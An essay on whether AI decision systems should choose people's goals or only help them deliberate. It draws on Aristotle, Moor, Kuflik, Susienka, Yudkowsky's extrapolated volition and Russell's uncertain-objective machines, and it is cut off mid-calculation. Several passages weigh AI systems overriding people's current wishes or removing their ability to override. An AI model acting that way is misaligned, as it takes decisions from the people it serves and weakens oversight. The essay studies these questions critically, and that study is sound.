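# Automating ends or supporting deliberation about them: an objection to AI decision systems

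## Ends, means and what a decision system does

An AI decision system is software that ranks, recommends or carries out courses of action. Some systems work out how to reach a goal that people have already set, as a navigation program does once the driver has entered an address. Others decide what the goal should be, or how much each of several goals should count, sometimes openly and sometimes only through the way their makers built them. Critics object that software that decides goals takes over something people ought to do for themselves, which software that only finds ways to reach a goal need not do. They would rather have AI help people think about which goals to pursue. Opponents of this objection think a system may sometimes be the better judge of which goals are worth pursuing, and sceptics doubt that anyone can clearly separate goals from the means of reaching them.

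### The vocabulary

An *end* is something a person or group aims at. A *means* is whatever they choose because it serves an end they already have. Many ends are *intermediate*, meaning that somebody wants them for the sake of a further end, as a student wants a place at medical school in order to become a doctor. A *final* end is one that somebody wants for its own sake, as most people want not to be in pain. The philosopher John Kleinig, who uses the same division, adds that it is contestable whether all of a person's ends fall under a single end such as living well. Nothing below requires that they do. Henry Richardson's chapter *Ends in deliberation* (1994) starts from the more ordinary observation that people have several ends, that these conflict, and that some regulate others, at least in certain contexts.

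*Deliberation about ends* is reasoning about what to aim at and how much each aim should count, as distinct from how to achieve those aims. *Self-determination*, or *autonomy*, means governing one's life by ends that one has adopted and can revise. A group can also have autonomy over its own affairs. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, separate this from the engineer's sense of the word, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it runs without anyone steering it. By their fairly demanding standard, a person who picks at random, or who simply does what an authority tells her, has made a choice without exercising autonomy. The standard does not require her to be consistent over the years, since decisions remain open to revision.

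In computing, an *objective function* is the formula a system uses to score options, including the weight it gives to each consideration.

### Whether people deliberate about ends at all

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle appears to deny that we deliberate about ends. He writes that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and asks how to reach it. They work backwards from the end, looking for what would bring it about and choosing the easiest and best way if there are several. They then ask what would bring that about, and continue until they reach something they can do themselves, which is the first step they carry out. If they find that a step is impossible, for example because they need money and can't get it, they give up. Some planning programs work in very nearly this way.

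Most later scholars have not stopped there. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is more literally "things toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two notions in it. One is a cause, such as a drug that relieves pain. The other is a constituent, something whose existence already counts as part of achieving the end. An afternoon in the garden without nausea is more a part of a comfortable life than a cause of one. Someone who asks what a comfortable year would consist of is therefore deliberating about the end itself, and until she has some answer, it is not very clear what the drug is a means to.

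Aurel Kolnai had already stated the thesis in the title of his 1961–2 article, "Deliberation is of Ends". His disagreement with Aristotle may be smaller than that title suggests. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, points out that Kolnai's examples, such as buying an encyclopaedia or being elected at the next election, serve broader "themes" or "interests", which Aristotle would have considered the ends.

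Cammack herself thinks Aristotle meant literally that we deliberate about "things toward the end", not about the end itself. She argues that if "things toward the end" includes deciding what the end is, "deliberation about the end" has no separate meaning, and a distinction he constantly relies on collapses. On her reading, he saw deliberation as the kind of reasoning that chooses between actions within one's own power, and he used different verbs, such as "search for" and "define", for inquiry into what human flourishing is. The only ends he ascribes to people as such are flourishing, its parts, and the end of whatever art a person practises, and in her view he thought these came from nature, not choice.

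Who is right about Aristotle matters little for a dispute about AI, because both readings leave room for reasoning about what to aim at, whatever one calls it. Cammack concedes that we still deliberate about most of what we ordinarily call ends, because from the agent's point of view these things serve flourishing. Her reading does challenge the idea that people set their own *ultimate* ends, which she regards as deeply ingrained in moral thought since Christianity and particularly since Kant. But a person could give up that idea and still want to do her own thinking about how to flourish this year.

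David Hume's view of reason is the more serious obstacle. He wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. If so, it can work out how to get what we desire but cannot criticise the desire. His modern followers soften this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, they hold that a person can criticise one end in the light of her others, and may put leisure below professional success because success matters more to her. In the most developed version of this position, the rational action is the one that best advances the whole set of her ends, allowing for how likely each outcome is. But to choose that action, she must already know how much leisure counts against success. The deliberation about ends that matters for decision systems is very often about such weights. Richardson's earlier *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends one account of how it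 might go, in which a person makes a vague end more specific and judges the result by how well it fits.

### A choice between two treatments

Suppose a patient has to choose between treatment A, which offers a longer life, and treatment B, which offers an easier one. On scales from 0 to 1, A rates 0.9 for length of life and 0.3 for comfort, and B rates 0.6 and 0.8. Let *w* be the weight on length of life, so that comfort gets the remaining 1 − *w*. Then:

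score of A = 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

score of B = 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

A wins when 0.3 + 0.6*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.2*w*, which means *w* must exceed 0.625. With *w* at 0.7, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.66, but with *w* at 0.5 the scores are 0.60 and 0.70. The medical facts are the same in both cases, so whoever sets *w* determines which treatment is chosen. Two doctors who agree on all four ratings can still recommend opposite treatments if one sets *w* above 0.625 and the other sets it below, and no further scan or trial would resolve their disagreement.

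The meaning of *w* depends entirely on the scales. Suppose the hospital decides its comfort ratings were too generous and halves them, to 0.15 for A and 0.4 for B. The threshold drops to about 0.45, so a patient whose weight is 0.5 now gets A instead of B, though her preferences haven't changed. A designer can therefore change the result without changing *w*. The formula also assumes that length and comfort trade against each other at a constant rate and that nothing else matters. No value of *w* can represent a woman who would put up with almost anything to reach her daughter's wedding in June, but with very little after it.

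### What the system might do with the weight

The system may **calculate** with a weight that the patient supplies. She gives 0.7 and it returns A.

It may **infer** the weight, for example from her past choices. Suppose that two years ago she turned down an operation rated 0.8 for length of life and 0.4 for comfort, and took a drug rated 0.6 and 0.7 instead. Under the formula, she would have preferred the drug only if *w* was below 0.6, and any weight below 0.6 yields B today. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if we ascribe preferences from behaviour alone, virtually anything a person does can count as maximising. Perhaps she misunderstood the operation, or had small children at the time and couldn't face a long recovery, but the system would still infer that *w* was below 0.6.

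The other kind of evidence, from similar patients, is less reliable. If six of ten similar patients have a weight of 0.9 and four have a weight of 0.2, the average is 0.62, just under the threshold. A system that used the average would therefore recommend B to everyone like them, even though six of the ten would have chosen A and none has a weight of 0.62.

The system may **set** the weight. A developer can write 0.7 into the program for every patient. If a system ranks treatments by expected survival, *w* is 1 even though nobody wrote down a weight, and its users may never learn that comfort was in question. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that machines can reason about means but get their fundamental ends from programmers, so "the system sets *w*" is usually shorthand for a developer, hospital or insurer setting it, on purpose or not. The important fact for the objection is that the patient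 did not set it.

Or it may **help** the patient work out the weight. She doesn't need an exact number, only to know whether her weight on length is above or below 0.625, which depends on whether A's advantage of 0.3 in length is worth more to her than B's advantage of 0.5 in comfort. A program can put that question in terms of months and symptoms, tell her how other people found life on A, or point out that her answer today conflicts with last week's. She may end up rejecting the formula because of the wedding. This is *decision support*, in which the system informs or questions the person deciding and leaves the choice to her. Even Aristotle allows for something of the sort when he remarks that we call in others on important questions because we distrust our own ability to decide.

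Under the objection, setting is unacceptable, calculating is acceptable in principle, and helping is recommended. James Moor's rule that computers should not set our basic goals draws roughly the same line. Inferring is disputed. In its favour, the weight is in some sense the patient's own if the inference is right, and she may lack the time or strength to spell it out. Against it, she never endorsed the number, and if Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that autonomy does not require conformity to one's past choices, an accurate record of what she used to want does not settle what she wants to aim at now. Critics and defenders alike see the version that averages over other people as closer to setting, since most of the evidence is not about her.

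The other boundaries between the roles are also unclear. A patient who types in 0.7 because the form suggested it has supplied the weight only in name. Laitinen and Sahlgren list willing deference, where someone adopts another's judgement instead of forming her own, among the obstacles to autonomy, and it can occur in any of the four roles. A program that helps by asking questions can include only some of the possible questions, and the selection may push *w* one way without anybody intending it.

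### How a machine holds a goal

In the example, the goal is visible as a formula with one adjustable number. Real systems vary in how visible their goals are, which affects how easily anyone can find out who decided what.

In a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a required state of affairs, the goal is a description of that state. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, stresses that such a goal is either achieved or not, so a planner in the famous paper-clip thought experiment would aim for *enough* paper clips, where a maximiser would go on making them. A planner for the patient would have requirements instead of *w*. If the goal demands a comfort rating of at least 0.5, only B qualifies. If it demands at least 0.7 for length of life, only A does, and if it demands both, the search fails and the planner returns nothing. Whoever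 wrote the cut-off points has therefore settled the trade-off that *w* settled before.

A system that maximises a score works like the treatment formula with prediction added. It uses a model to predict the possible outcomes of each action, scores them, weights each score by the outcome's probability and, in the simplest case, takes the action with the highest total. Dennis points to a gap between the measurable quantity that such a system maximises and the more abstract thing people mean by a goal, which is especially serious for a goal like serving humanity. The treatment formula has the same gap, since it uses a rating in place of comfort itself. She also observes that designers can combine scores with logical rules, so that any option that satisfies a rule beats any option that doesn't, whatever their scores. A rule against treatments with comfort ratings below 0.4 would exclude A at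 every value of *w*.

In reinforcement learning, the system discovers by trial and error which behaviour maximises a reward signal. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes that signal as a proxy for the task, defined by the developer or the user. It also describes more independent machines, which generate their own sub-goals for an assigned task, and open-ended learners, which discover new goals as they explore but are still assigned the task of learning as much as possible by a person. The paper treats setting final goals as a mark of human or full autonomy.

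Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the hardest case to interpret. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a common method of further training, people then compare pairs of its replies and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgements as a score, and the developers adjust the first model so that its replies score higher. Developers may also supplement or replace the human ratings by having a model judge or revise replies against written principles. The score applies to replies, not to what happens to patients, so a rater who likes confident answers rewards confidence whatever treatment the reply recommends.

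When the patient describes A and B to a chatbot and asks which to take, the reply reflects a trade-off between length of life and comfort that isn't written in any line of code. The trade-off comes from the text the model learned from, the pooled judgements of raters who never met her, and any of the principles that bear on medical advice or on leaving people to make their own decisions. Her wording matters too. If she states her priorities, the model can calculate with them. If she doesn't, it may guess them from what she has let slip about her family, or just recommend A. It may also ask her what she hopes the next year will be like. One program can take on all four roles in a single conversation, and she may not notice when it switches.

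## Why choosing ends is said to belong to people

### Moor on competence and values

The philosopher James Moor proposed a limit on computer decisions when computers still made very few important ones. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) separates the question of competence (how well a computer makes a kind of decision) from the question of values (whether people should let it make that decision even if it does so well).

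Moor thought competence should be judged on evidence. When someone bets on horses, each choice turns out right or wrong, and a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't have to explain how. Choosing a career or grading essays leaves no clear record of that kind, so anyone assessing the decision has to look at the reasons for it. Moor thought computers could sometimes be shown to be competent in this way too. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision.

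On values, he considers three rules and rejects them all. One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He sees its appeal because people enjoy deciding things, and a computer that told us which shoe to put on first would only make life worse. But if a computer could choose medical treatments so well that it saved many lives, he thinks there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it choose, whatever people wanted. Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make better. But he points out that some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them could be worth some loss of competence. The rule he finds most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers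 took over, there would be a good case for removing the passengers' override.

Each time, Moor asks whether using the computer would better serve human goals. He calls this an instrumental view, and the only thing he prohibits under it is letting computers decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His basic goals include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We can judge any other decision by how well it serves these goals, but by definition there are no further goals by which to judge the basic ones. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we also have an obvious reason to stop them from replacing those ends with others, such as the welfare of computers to the detriment of humans.

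Moor describes Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which scored board positions with a formula and changed the formula's weights as it played more games. This was no cause for worry, because anyone could see whether the new weights won more often. Now suppose a hospital's program changed the weight on length of life in its treatment formula. The hospital might find that its patients were living longer but in more pain. It couldn't judge whether this was an improvement without already knowing how much length of life should count against comfort.

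Moor thinks his prohibition rules out little, because basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. That may be true of the goals, but patients have to set priorities among them whenever they choose between a longer life and an easier one. If the prohibition covers those priorities, it rules out a good deal more than he suggests. If it covers only very general priorities, a hospital's software would still be allowed to decide for the patient how to weigh a longer life against an easier one. Also, the lack of a further standard for judging basic goals affects people as much as computers. If nothing could show that a computer had chosen these goals well, nothing could show that we had. So Moor can't be relying on the idea that people choose them better. His reason is that the goals are ours, and a tool that changed them would no longer be serving us. This does not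 explain what would be wrong with a computer that gave us goals we were glad to have.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The worry is older than Moor's paper. Around 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, complained that Americans prized "know-how" but had too little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He did not propose a list of forbidden decisions. Weckert (2007), in *Computer Ethics*, an anthology that reprints Moor's paper, quotes Wiener's later advice that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, because by the time a machine is finished it may be too late to prevent disaster.

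Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, wanted to forbid computers from making some decisions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer. He conceded that computers could make judicial decisions, some of which might even be correct. But he objected that they would always make them on bases that no human being should accept, because a computer is an outsider to human affairs.

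Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may know nothing of local customs and still treat infections better than anyone in the village. Similarly, a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing drugs for one. Moor also finds "bases" ambiguous. Weizenbaum might mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give, but hasn't shown that either must always be unacceptable. Moor can imagine a computer that justifies its decisions with detailed precedents, or even with a superb philosophical theory of justice.

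Moor's reply works if Weizenbaum means that computers must judge badly. But Weizenbaum had already granted that they might judge correctly, so his complaint may have been about who is doing the judging, which Moor's discussion of competence does not address. Moor's imagined theory of justice also creates a problem for his own position. Such a theory would presumably address priorities among basic values, which he goes on to say computers must never decide.

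### The argument from self-determination

The objection to letting systems settle ends doesn't have to rest on the difficulty of checking their work. In its simplest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has a strong claim to govern her own life.
2. To govern her own life, she has to decide what to aim at and how much each aim counts, but she does not in general have to work out for herself how to achieve those aims.
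3. If a system settles her ends, she does not decide what to aim at or how much each aim counts.
4. So a system that settles her ends takes from her something to which she has a strong claim, and a system that only works out means need not do so.

Premise 2 marks the difference between delegating ends and delegating means. Without its second half, the argument would condemn navigation programs as well.

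In support of premise 1, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that people can form their own valuations and act on them, that this makes a valuable way of living possible, and that others therefore have a duty to respect it. The duty is weighty, but a weightier one can override it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish having the capacity for self-government from exercising it. A hostage still has the capacity but can't use it. The same is true of a patient whose hospital uses one weight for everybody. She is still able to decide, but that would be a poor defence of the hospital.

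An example from Rubel and his colleagues supports premise 2, although it doesn't involve computers. Bari lives in an isolated community, where her family expects her to care for her relatives, cook and obey her husband. She has a lot of freedom in how she does these things. Rubel and his colleagues conclude that she can be autonomous in particular decisions while lacking autonomy over her life as a whole. In the terms used here, her plentiful control over means does not make up for having hardly any control over ends. A woman who decides for herself to become a nurse and then follows the hospital's protocols to the letter controls fewer of the details than Bari does, but it would be odd to say that she isn't running her own life.

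Premise 3 is the most vulnerable. Nobody invents her values from nothing, and Rubel and colleagues accept that people can take values from their families and communities and still hold them autonomously. They also discuss the philosopher John Christman's view that a competent person's values are her own if she *would* not feel alienated from them after sustained critical reflection, including reflection on how she came to have them. By this test, a weight of 0.7 that came from a program could be the patient's own even if she never thought about it, as long as such reflection would not have alienated her from it. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs a more demanding standard, such as exercising autonomy, which involves actually examining one's values and acting on them. By that standard, the premise is true when the system's answer replaces the patient's own judgement, but false when she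 treats the answer as a suggestion and thinks it over. The patient who freely agrees to let a system choose for her is a harder case, because that agreement may itself be an exercise of autonomy.

The self-determination argument goes further than Moor's because it would hold even if the machine chose well. Suppose the program uses 0.7, and the patient would have arrived at 0.7 herself after a week of thinking. Moor's worry about checking hardly applies, since her own judgement would have confirmed the number. But she still hasn't decided how much a longer life is worth to her. In a single case the loss may be small, and she may be glad to have been spared the week. Moor does mention the pleasure and freedom of deciding, but only as benefits to weigh against others, such as lives saved, whereas the self-determination argument is that other people owe it to her to respect that the decision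 is hers.

However, the argument cannot support Moor's word "never". If a weightier duty can override the duty to respect autonomy, a system may in some emergencies decide what a patient would otherwise have decided for herself. The argument covers more decisions than Moor's rule, including ordinary ones about treatment or work, but it allows exceptions to all of them.

### When handing over authority becomes abdication

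People also defer to other people, often sensibly, so a defender of the argument has to say when this is acceptable. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik gives the fullest early answer in *Computers in control* (1999). He holds that autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up checking from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and withdrawing the authority if it isn't.

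Kuflik reaches this conclusion by distinguishing six senses of "responsible". A computer can be called responsible for a decision in the way that a storm is responsible for a fallen tree, or the heart for pumping blood. Moral responsibility is more demanding, since it requires an agent who can give reasons, listen to better ones, apologise and make amends. People decide to rely on a computer, so they have to answer for the arrangement, and Kuflik thinks they can't do so responsibly unless they keep what he calls oversight responsibility.

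Kuflik's autonomous person can exercise oversight without constant supervision, by staying alert to signs that something has gone badly wrong and doing a thorough review only now and then. A patient who trusts an excellent doctor hasn't abdicated anything, but she would have if she kept obeying him when he turned up drunk and prescribed something bizarre. Oversight doesn't always require an override in the moment either. A pilot shouldn't take over from a reliable automatic pilot because he is bored and thinks he could save 5% on fuel, but he should if the plane is flying into the side of a mountain. Kuflik allows that in rare cases it might be wise to give up even the emergency override, but he holds that people may never give up the option of reviewing the system later and ending its role. He therefore doubts that he and Moor really disagree, since passengers in Moor's cars cannot grab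 the wheel, but Moor still holds people responsible for continuing to ask whether the cars should be driving.

This condition is easy to meet when a system only finds means. A traveller can tell that her navigation program has failed because she knows which town she wanted to reach. If the program also picked the town, she can still judge whether she likes it there, but only by her other ends, such as quiet or being near her sister. So she can hand over some of her ends and keep oversight, as long as she has enough others to judge by. If one system settled all of them, or gradually changed the ones she judges by, she could review it every year and would always be satisfied. Moor's point about the missing standard therefore applies to Kuflik's test as well.

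At the end of his paper, Kuflik imagines machines that are morally better than we are and never fail to do what is just and kind. He asks whether people should step aside for them, or serve them as some now serve a god. He suspects that neither response fits what morality is about, and that a decent person's task may be to lead her own life honestly, justly and kindly while encouraging others to live conscientiously too. He offers this tentatively and with little argument, but it is still one of the clearer statements of the idea that machines that chose better than people would not be a replacement for them.

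### Understanding what one aims at

A person who accepts a system's verdict about what matters may not see why it matters. The philosopher Alison Hills raises a version of this concern about moral testimony, which means taking someone else's word on a moral question. In an example from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor doesn't think through the ethics of eating meat but asks a friend, who tells her it is wrong. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding. For Hills, moral understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow explanations of why something is right or wrong and to draw further conclusions for oneself.

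That may matter even if Eleanor stops eating meat. One reason, which *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes from Hills, is that a virtuous person is an authority on what is right and doesn't merely have access to one. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills also argues that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers the possibility that trusting moral testimony damages a person's moral character.

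There is also a more practical reason for people to choose their own ends when they use decision systems. If a program only tells a patient to give extra months of life a weight of 0.7, she won't know what to do with that number when her daughter's wedding moves from June to September. She could work out what the new date means for her if she understood why she wanted the extra months.

The best reply accepts most of this. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that moral understanding has a special connection to virtue and that testimony can at best give us knowledge. But this shows only that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, which need not make it bad. It also doesn't follow that a person would understand more if she ignored a reliable source. Eleanor could believe her friend today and think about the reasons tomorrow. A program that sets out its reasons,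 as MYCIN could to a limited extent, might even help her do that.

This reply seems right, so the appeal to understanding can't support a ban, though it can support a preference for systems that explain themselves over systems that only announce an answer. Hills's argument also may not fully apply here. She is discussing moral questions, and how much a patient should value comfort against length of life may not be one. There may be no fact about it for a program to know, in which case a patient who defers to the program gets neither understanding nor knowledge.

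### Taking part

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, connects choosing with well-being. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he rejects theories that define a good life by an end state such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a government could in principle produce that state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He argues that the core of well-being is successful engagement with valuable pursuits, which nobody can achieve passively.

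He also doubts that there is always a best answer for a system to find. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best profession for her, since several others may be no worse. When values conflict like this, he sees good reason to give the choice to people, who express and develop their tastes and characters by choosing among reasonable options. Ruth Chang gives a related role to commitment. Some apparent inconsistency between human decision-makers may then be acceptable. Tasioulas complains that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, leaving aside the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants.

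Tasioulas thinks people may have a claim to decide even where there is one correct answer. He contrasts diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. For diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and few patients will care whether it comes from a person or a program. Using a robot judge would sacrifice something important, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's, because the rule of law involves reciprocity among fellow citizens. The patient's case has elements of both. She probably wants the most accurate scan available, but that doesn't mean she wants a machine to decide what she should use the next year for.

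One reply is that people can take part in something valuable without choosing it. A violinist can be fully engaged in playing a symphony that the conductor picked, and most jobs are like hers in this respect. The value of participation is therefore mainly a reason to keep people active, not to keep them in charge of ends. This reply doesn't undermine Tasioulas's point about careers, which concerns what people gain from choosing itself, and the violinist presumably did choose to be a musician. But he also says that autonomy has to be balanced against other values, such as treating like cases alike, and that there may be no single best balance.

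A similar argument about participation gives even less reason to treat choosing ends as special. Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, argues that the value of many goods depends on how they come about, particularly on whether people helped produce them. He tells a story in which machines take over one human activity after another. A composing system stores 24 million hours of magnificent music, laboratories accumulate knowledge that no human has, and software provides conversation and then sex. Eventually people stop having children, and visiting aliens find a planet of busy machinery with no people left.

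Lenman admits that the story is not very likely, but uses it to ask what we would lose if we kept the goods and dropped the human contribution. A machine can tell you that it is delighted about your pay rise, but it doesn't care, so you haven't had the conversation you wanted. He adds that people need to be of use. A wealthy playboy may be happy enough, but many people in his position would start to wonder what use they were to anyone. Lenman concludes that treating people merely as ends, whom others serve and who serve nobody, dehumanises them as surely as treating them merely as means.

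The people in Lenman's story still have their own ends, such as music and company, and the trouble comes from delegating the means to machines. In a smaller example from Kuflik, a program works out what your mother would like for her birthday, orders it and pays for it. You supplied the end of pleasing her, and the program found an excellent means, but much of the point of giving a present was that you should think about her. Both cases suggest that delegating means can do harm. This is compatible with premise 2, which is only that a person doesn't *in general* have to find the means herself in order to govern her own life, because her life can be poorer for reasons other than a loss of self-government.

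### What deciders owe to other people

The objection takes a different form when people make decisions about others rather than themselves, as judges, doctors and insurers do. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts would.

Susienka's central idea is *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a treatment that would save him, she thinks he is owed a decision by a person who appreciates what it means for his particular life. That person must also endorse the decision and "bear the moral weight" of it. She doesn't think an AI system can take that person's place, because it has no self-consciousness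 and doesn't share human vulnerability. Her objection applies even when the system makes no mistake, unlike the familiar worry that nobody will be accountable when it does. Weizenbaum, who disliked even the correct decisions of a computer judge, may have had a similar concern.

Following John Dewey, Susienka also argues that people thrive partly by taking *effective responsibility* for their societies, and that they may lose both the habit and the ability if they hand decisions over to machines. A judge who has to apply a harsh sentencing law to the man in front of her may start to wonder whether the law is a good one. She is then deliberating about ends, even while she applies ends that the legislature has already chosen. If a program produced the same sentence, no one would have that occasion to question the law.

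Susienka doubts that having a person review and sign the program's verdict would be enough. She cites a Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns that such reviewers may be reluctant to intervene and may end up mainly taking the blame. She also points to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its makers did not intend courts to rely on it alone, but Susienka says courts often do.

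One of Susienka's weaker objections is that AI systems judge people by statistics, because, she says, probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But a good doctor who looks her patient in the eye also relies on survival rates, and the patient would be worse off if she didn't. The appeal to dignity has a more serious problem. A defendant from a group that human judges have long treated unfairly might prefer the fairer program, and it is hard to see how overruling him would show him respect. Susienka concedes this, saying that she doesn't want to stop people from having AI judges if they want them, and that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which cases those are.

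A defendant can waive a right of that kind, but his choice settles only what the court owes him. If most defendants chose the program, fewer judges would have to look at how a law affects people, and citizens who had never been to court would bear the loss.

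## The case for letting systems settle ends

Most defenders of systems that settle ends want a machine to work out people's real goals, or the goals they would have under better conditions, and to act on those rather than give people goals of its own. They think this would serve people better than following their instructions literally, and would be much safer than having programmers write down the right goals once and for all.

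### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of very powerful AI, makes the most ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Fred's *decision* is to ask for box A, while his *volition* is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

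Yudkowsky wanted a future superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to start from the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work roughly like this:

1. The system models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each of them would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking for longer.
3. It allows for the kind of person each one wishes to be. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. The system finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. It therefore leaves the murder out of his volition.
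4. It predicts how people would change each other's minds as they went on living and arguing together, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. It looks for wishes on which these extrapolated people agree, and acts on those.

Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be slower to steer people towards something than to hold them back from something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the system would have little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but might have good reason to stop us from destroying it. By the end of the essay, he had moved these rules out of the starting procedure because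 he feared they would make it too hard to replace that procedure with a better one.

Suppose the patient choosing between treatments A and B puts a weight of 0.5 on length of life today, but would settle on 0.7 after a month of talking to her daughter. She chooses B today, but her volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is closer to A.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for not programming in the values people hold now. Any list of values would be too short, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine that served only the ten on somebody's list might protect us from harm but take away our liberty. Present values may also be bad, as support for racial segregation was within living memory. And programmers have no special right to choose for everyone else. If terrorists were building such a machine and sincerely feared getting it wrong, Yudkowsky would want them to include the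 whole world in the extrapolation and not trust their present selves, so he thinks he should do the same.

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide to the book, describes it as choosing a way to specify what we value and leaving the hard intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom's reason, quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post on his thirteenth chapter, is that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes Bostrom's view that it is especially difficult to make a machine behave ethically. If Davis is right, designers have less need for an indirect method, although the ethics they gave the machine would still be today's.

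Yudkowsky does not think he is taking self-determination away from anyone. He counts it as an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an "external god", and he expects people to vote directly once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He would prefer the system to set a few background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. He claims no moral authority for it and would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match its output. Critics of AI that settles ends could agree with much of this, but until the direct voting begins, the system may overrule what people want now if it predicts that they would later be horrified.

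The proposal also depends on people's extrapolated wishes agreeing. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle about a simulated board. Their lives have given them such different concerns that more knowledge and time might not lead them to agree. Gonzalez (2019) points out in *The Most Important Question in AI Alignment* that whether people would converge under ideal conditions is largely a scientific question, which no one has the evidence to answer.

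Agreement among a majority could be a problem too. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because that would impose his own values and he would probably get some of the rights wrong. The most he allows is a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the system from starting but can't adjust it.

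### Machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more modest proposal. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, explain that he blames the "standard model" of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. Designers cannot state their objectives precisely enough, so they risk getting what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as King Midas did. Russell would have machines pursue *our* objectives while remaining uncertain what these are. Such a machine should learn about our ends from what we do and say, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let us switch it off.

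An example with invented numbers shows where the reason comes from. A program has to choose whether to give a patient a treatment. It assigns a 60% chance that the treatment serves her ends, which it scores as +10, and a 40% chance that it goes against them, which it scores as −10. Going ahead without asking has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing scores 0. But if the program proposes the treatment and lets her stop it, and she knows her own ends, she will allow the treatment if it serves them and stop it if it goes against them. The expected score is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the program does best by leaving the choice to her. If it assigned a 100% chance that the treatment served her ends, asking her would not raise the expected score.

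She may not know her own ends perfectly, however. Let *e* be the chance that she makes the wrong call, whether the treatment is good or bad for her. Then:

score for leaving it to her = 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

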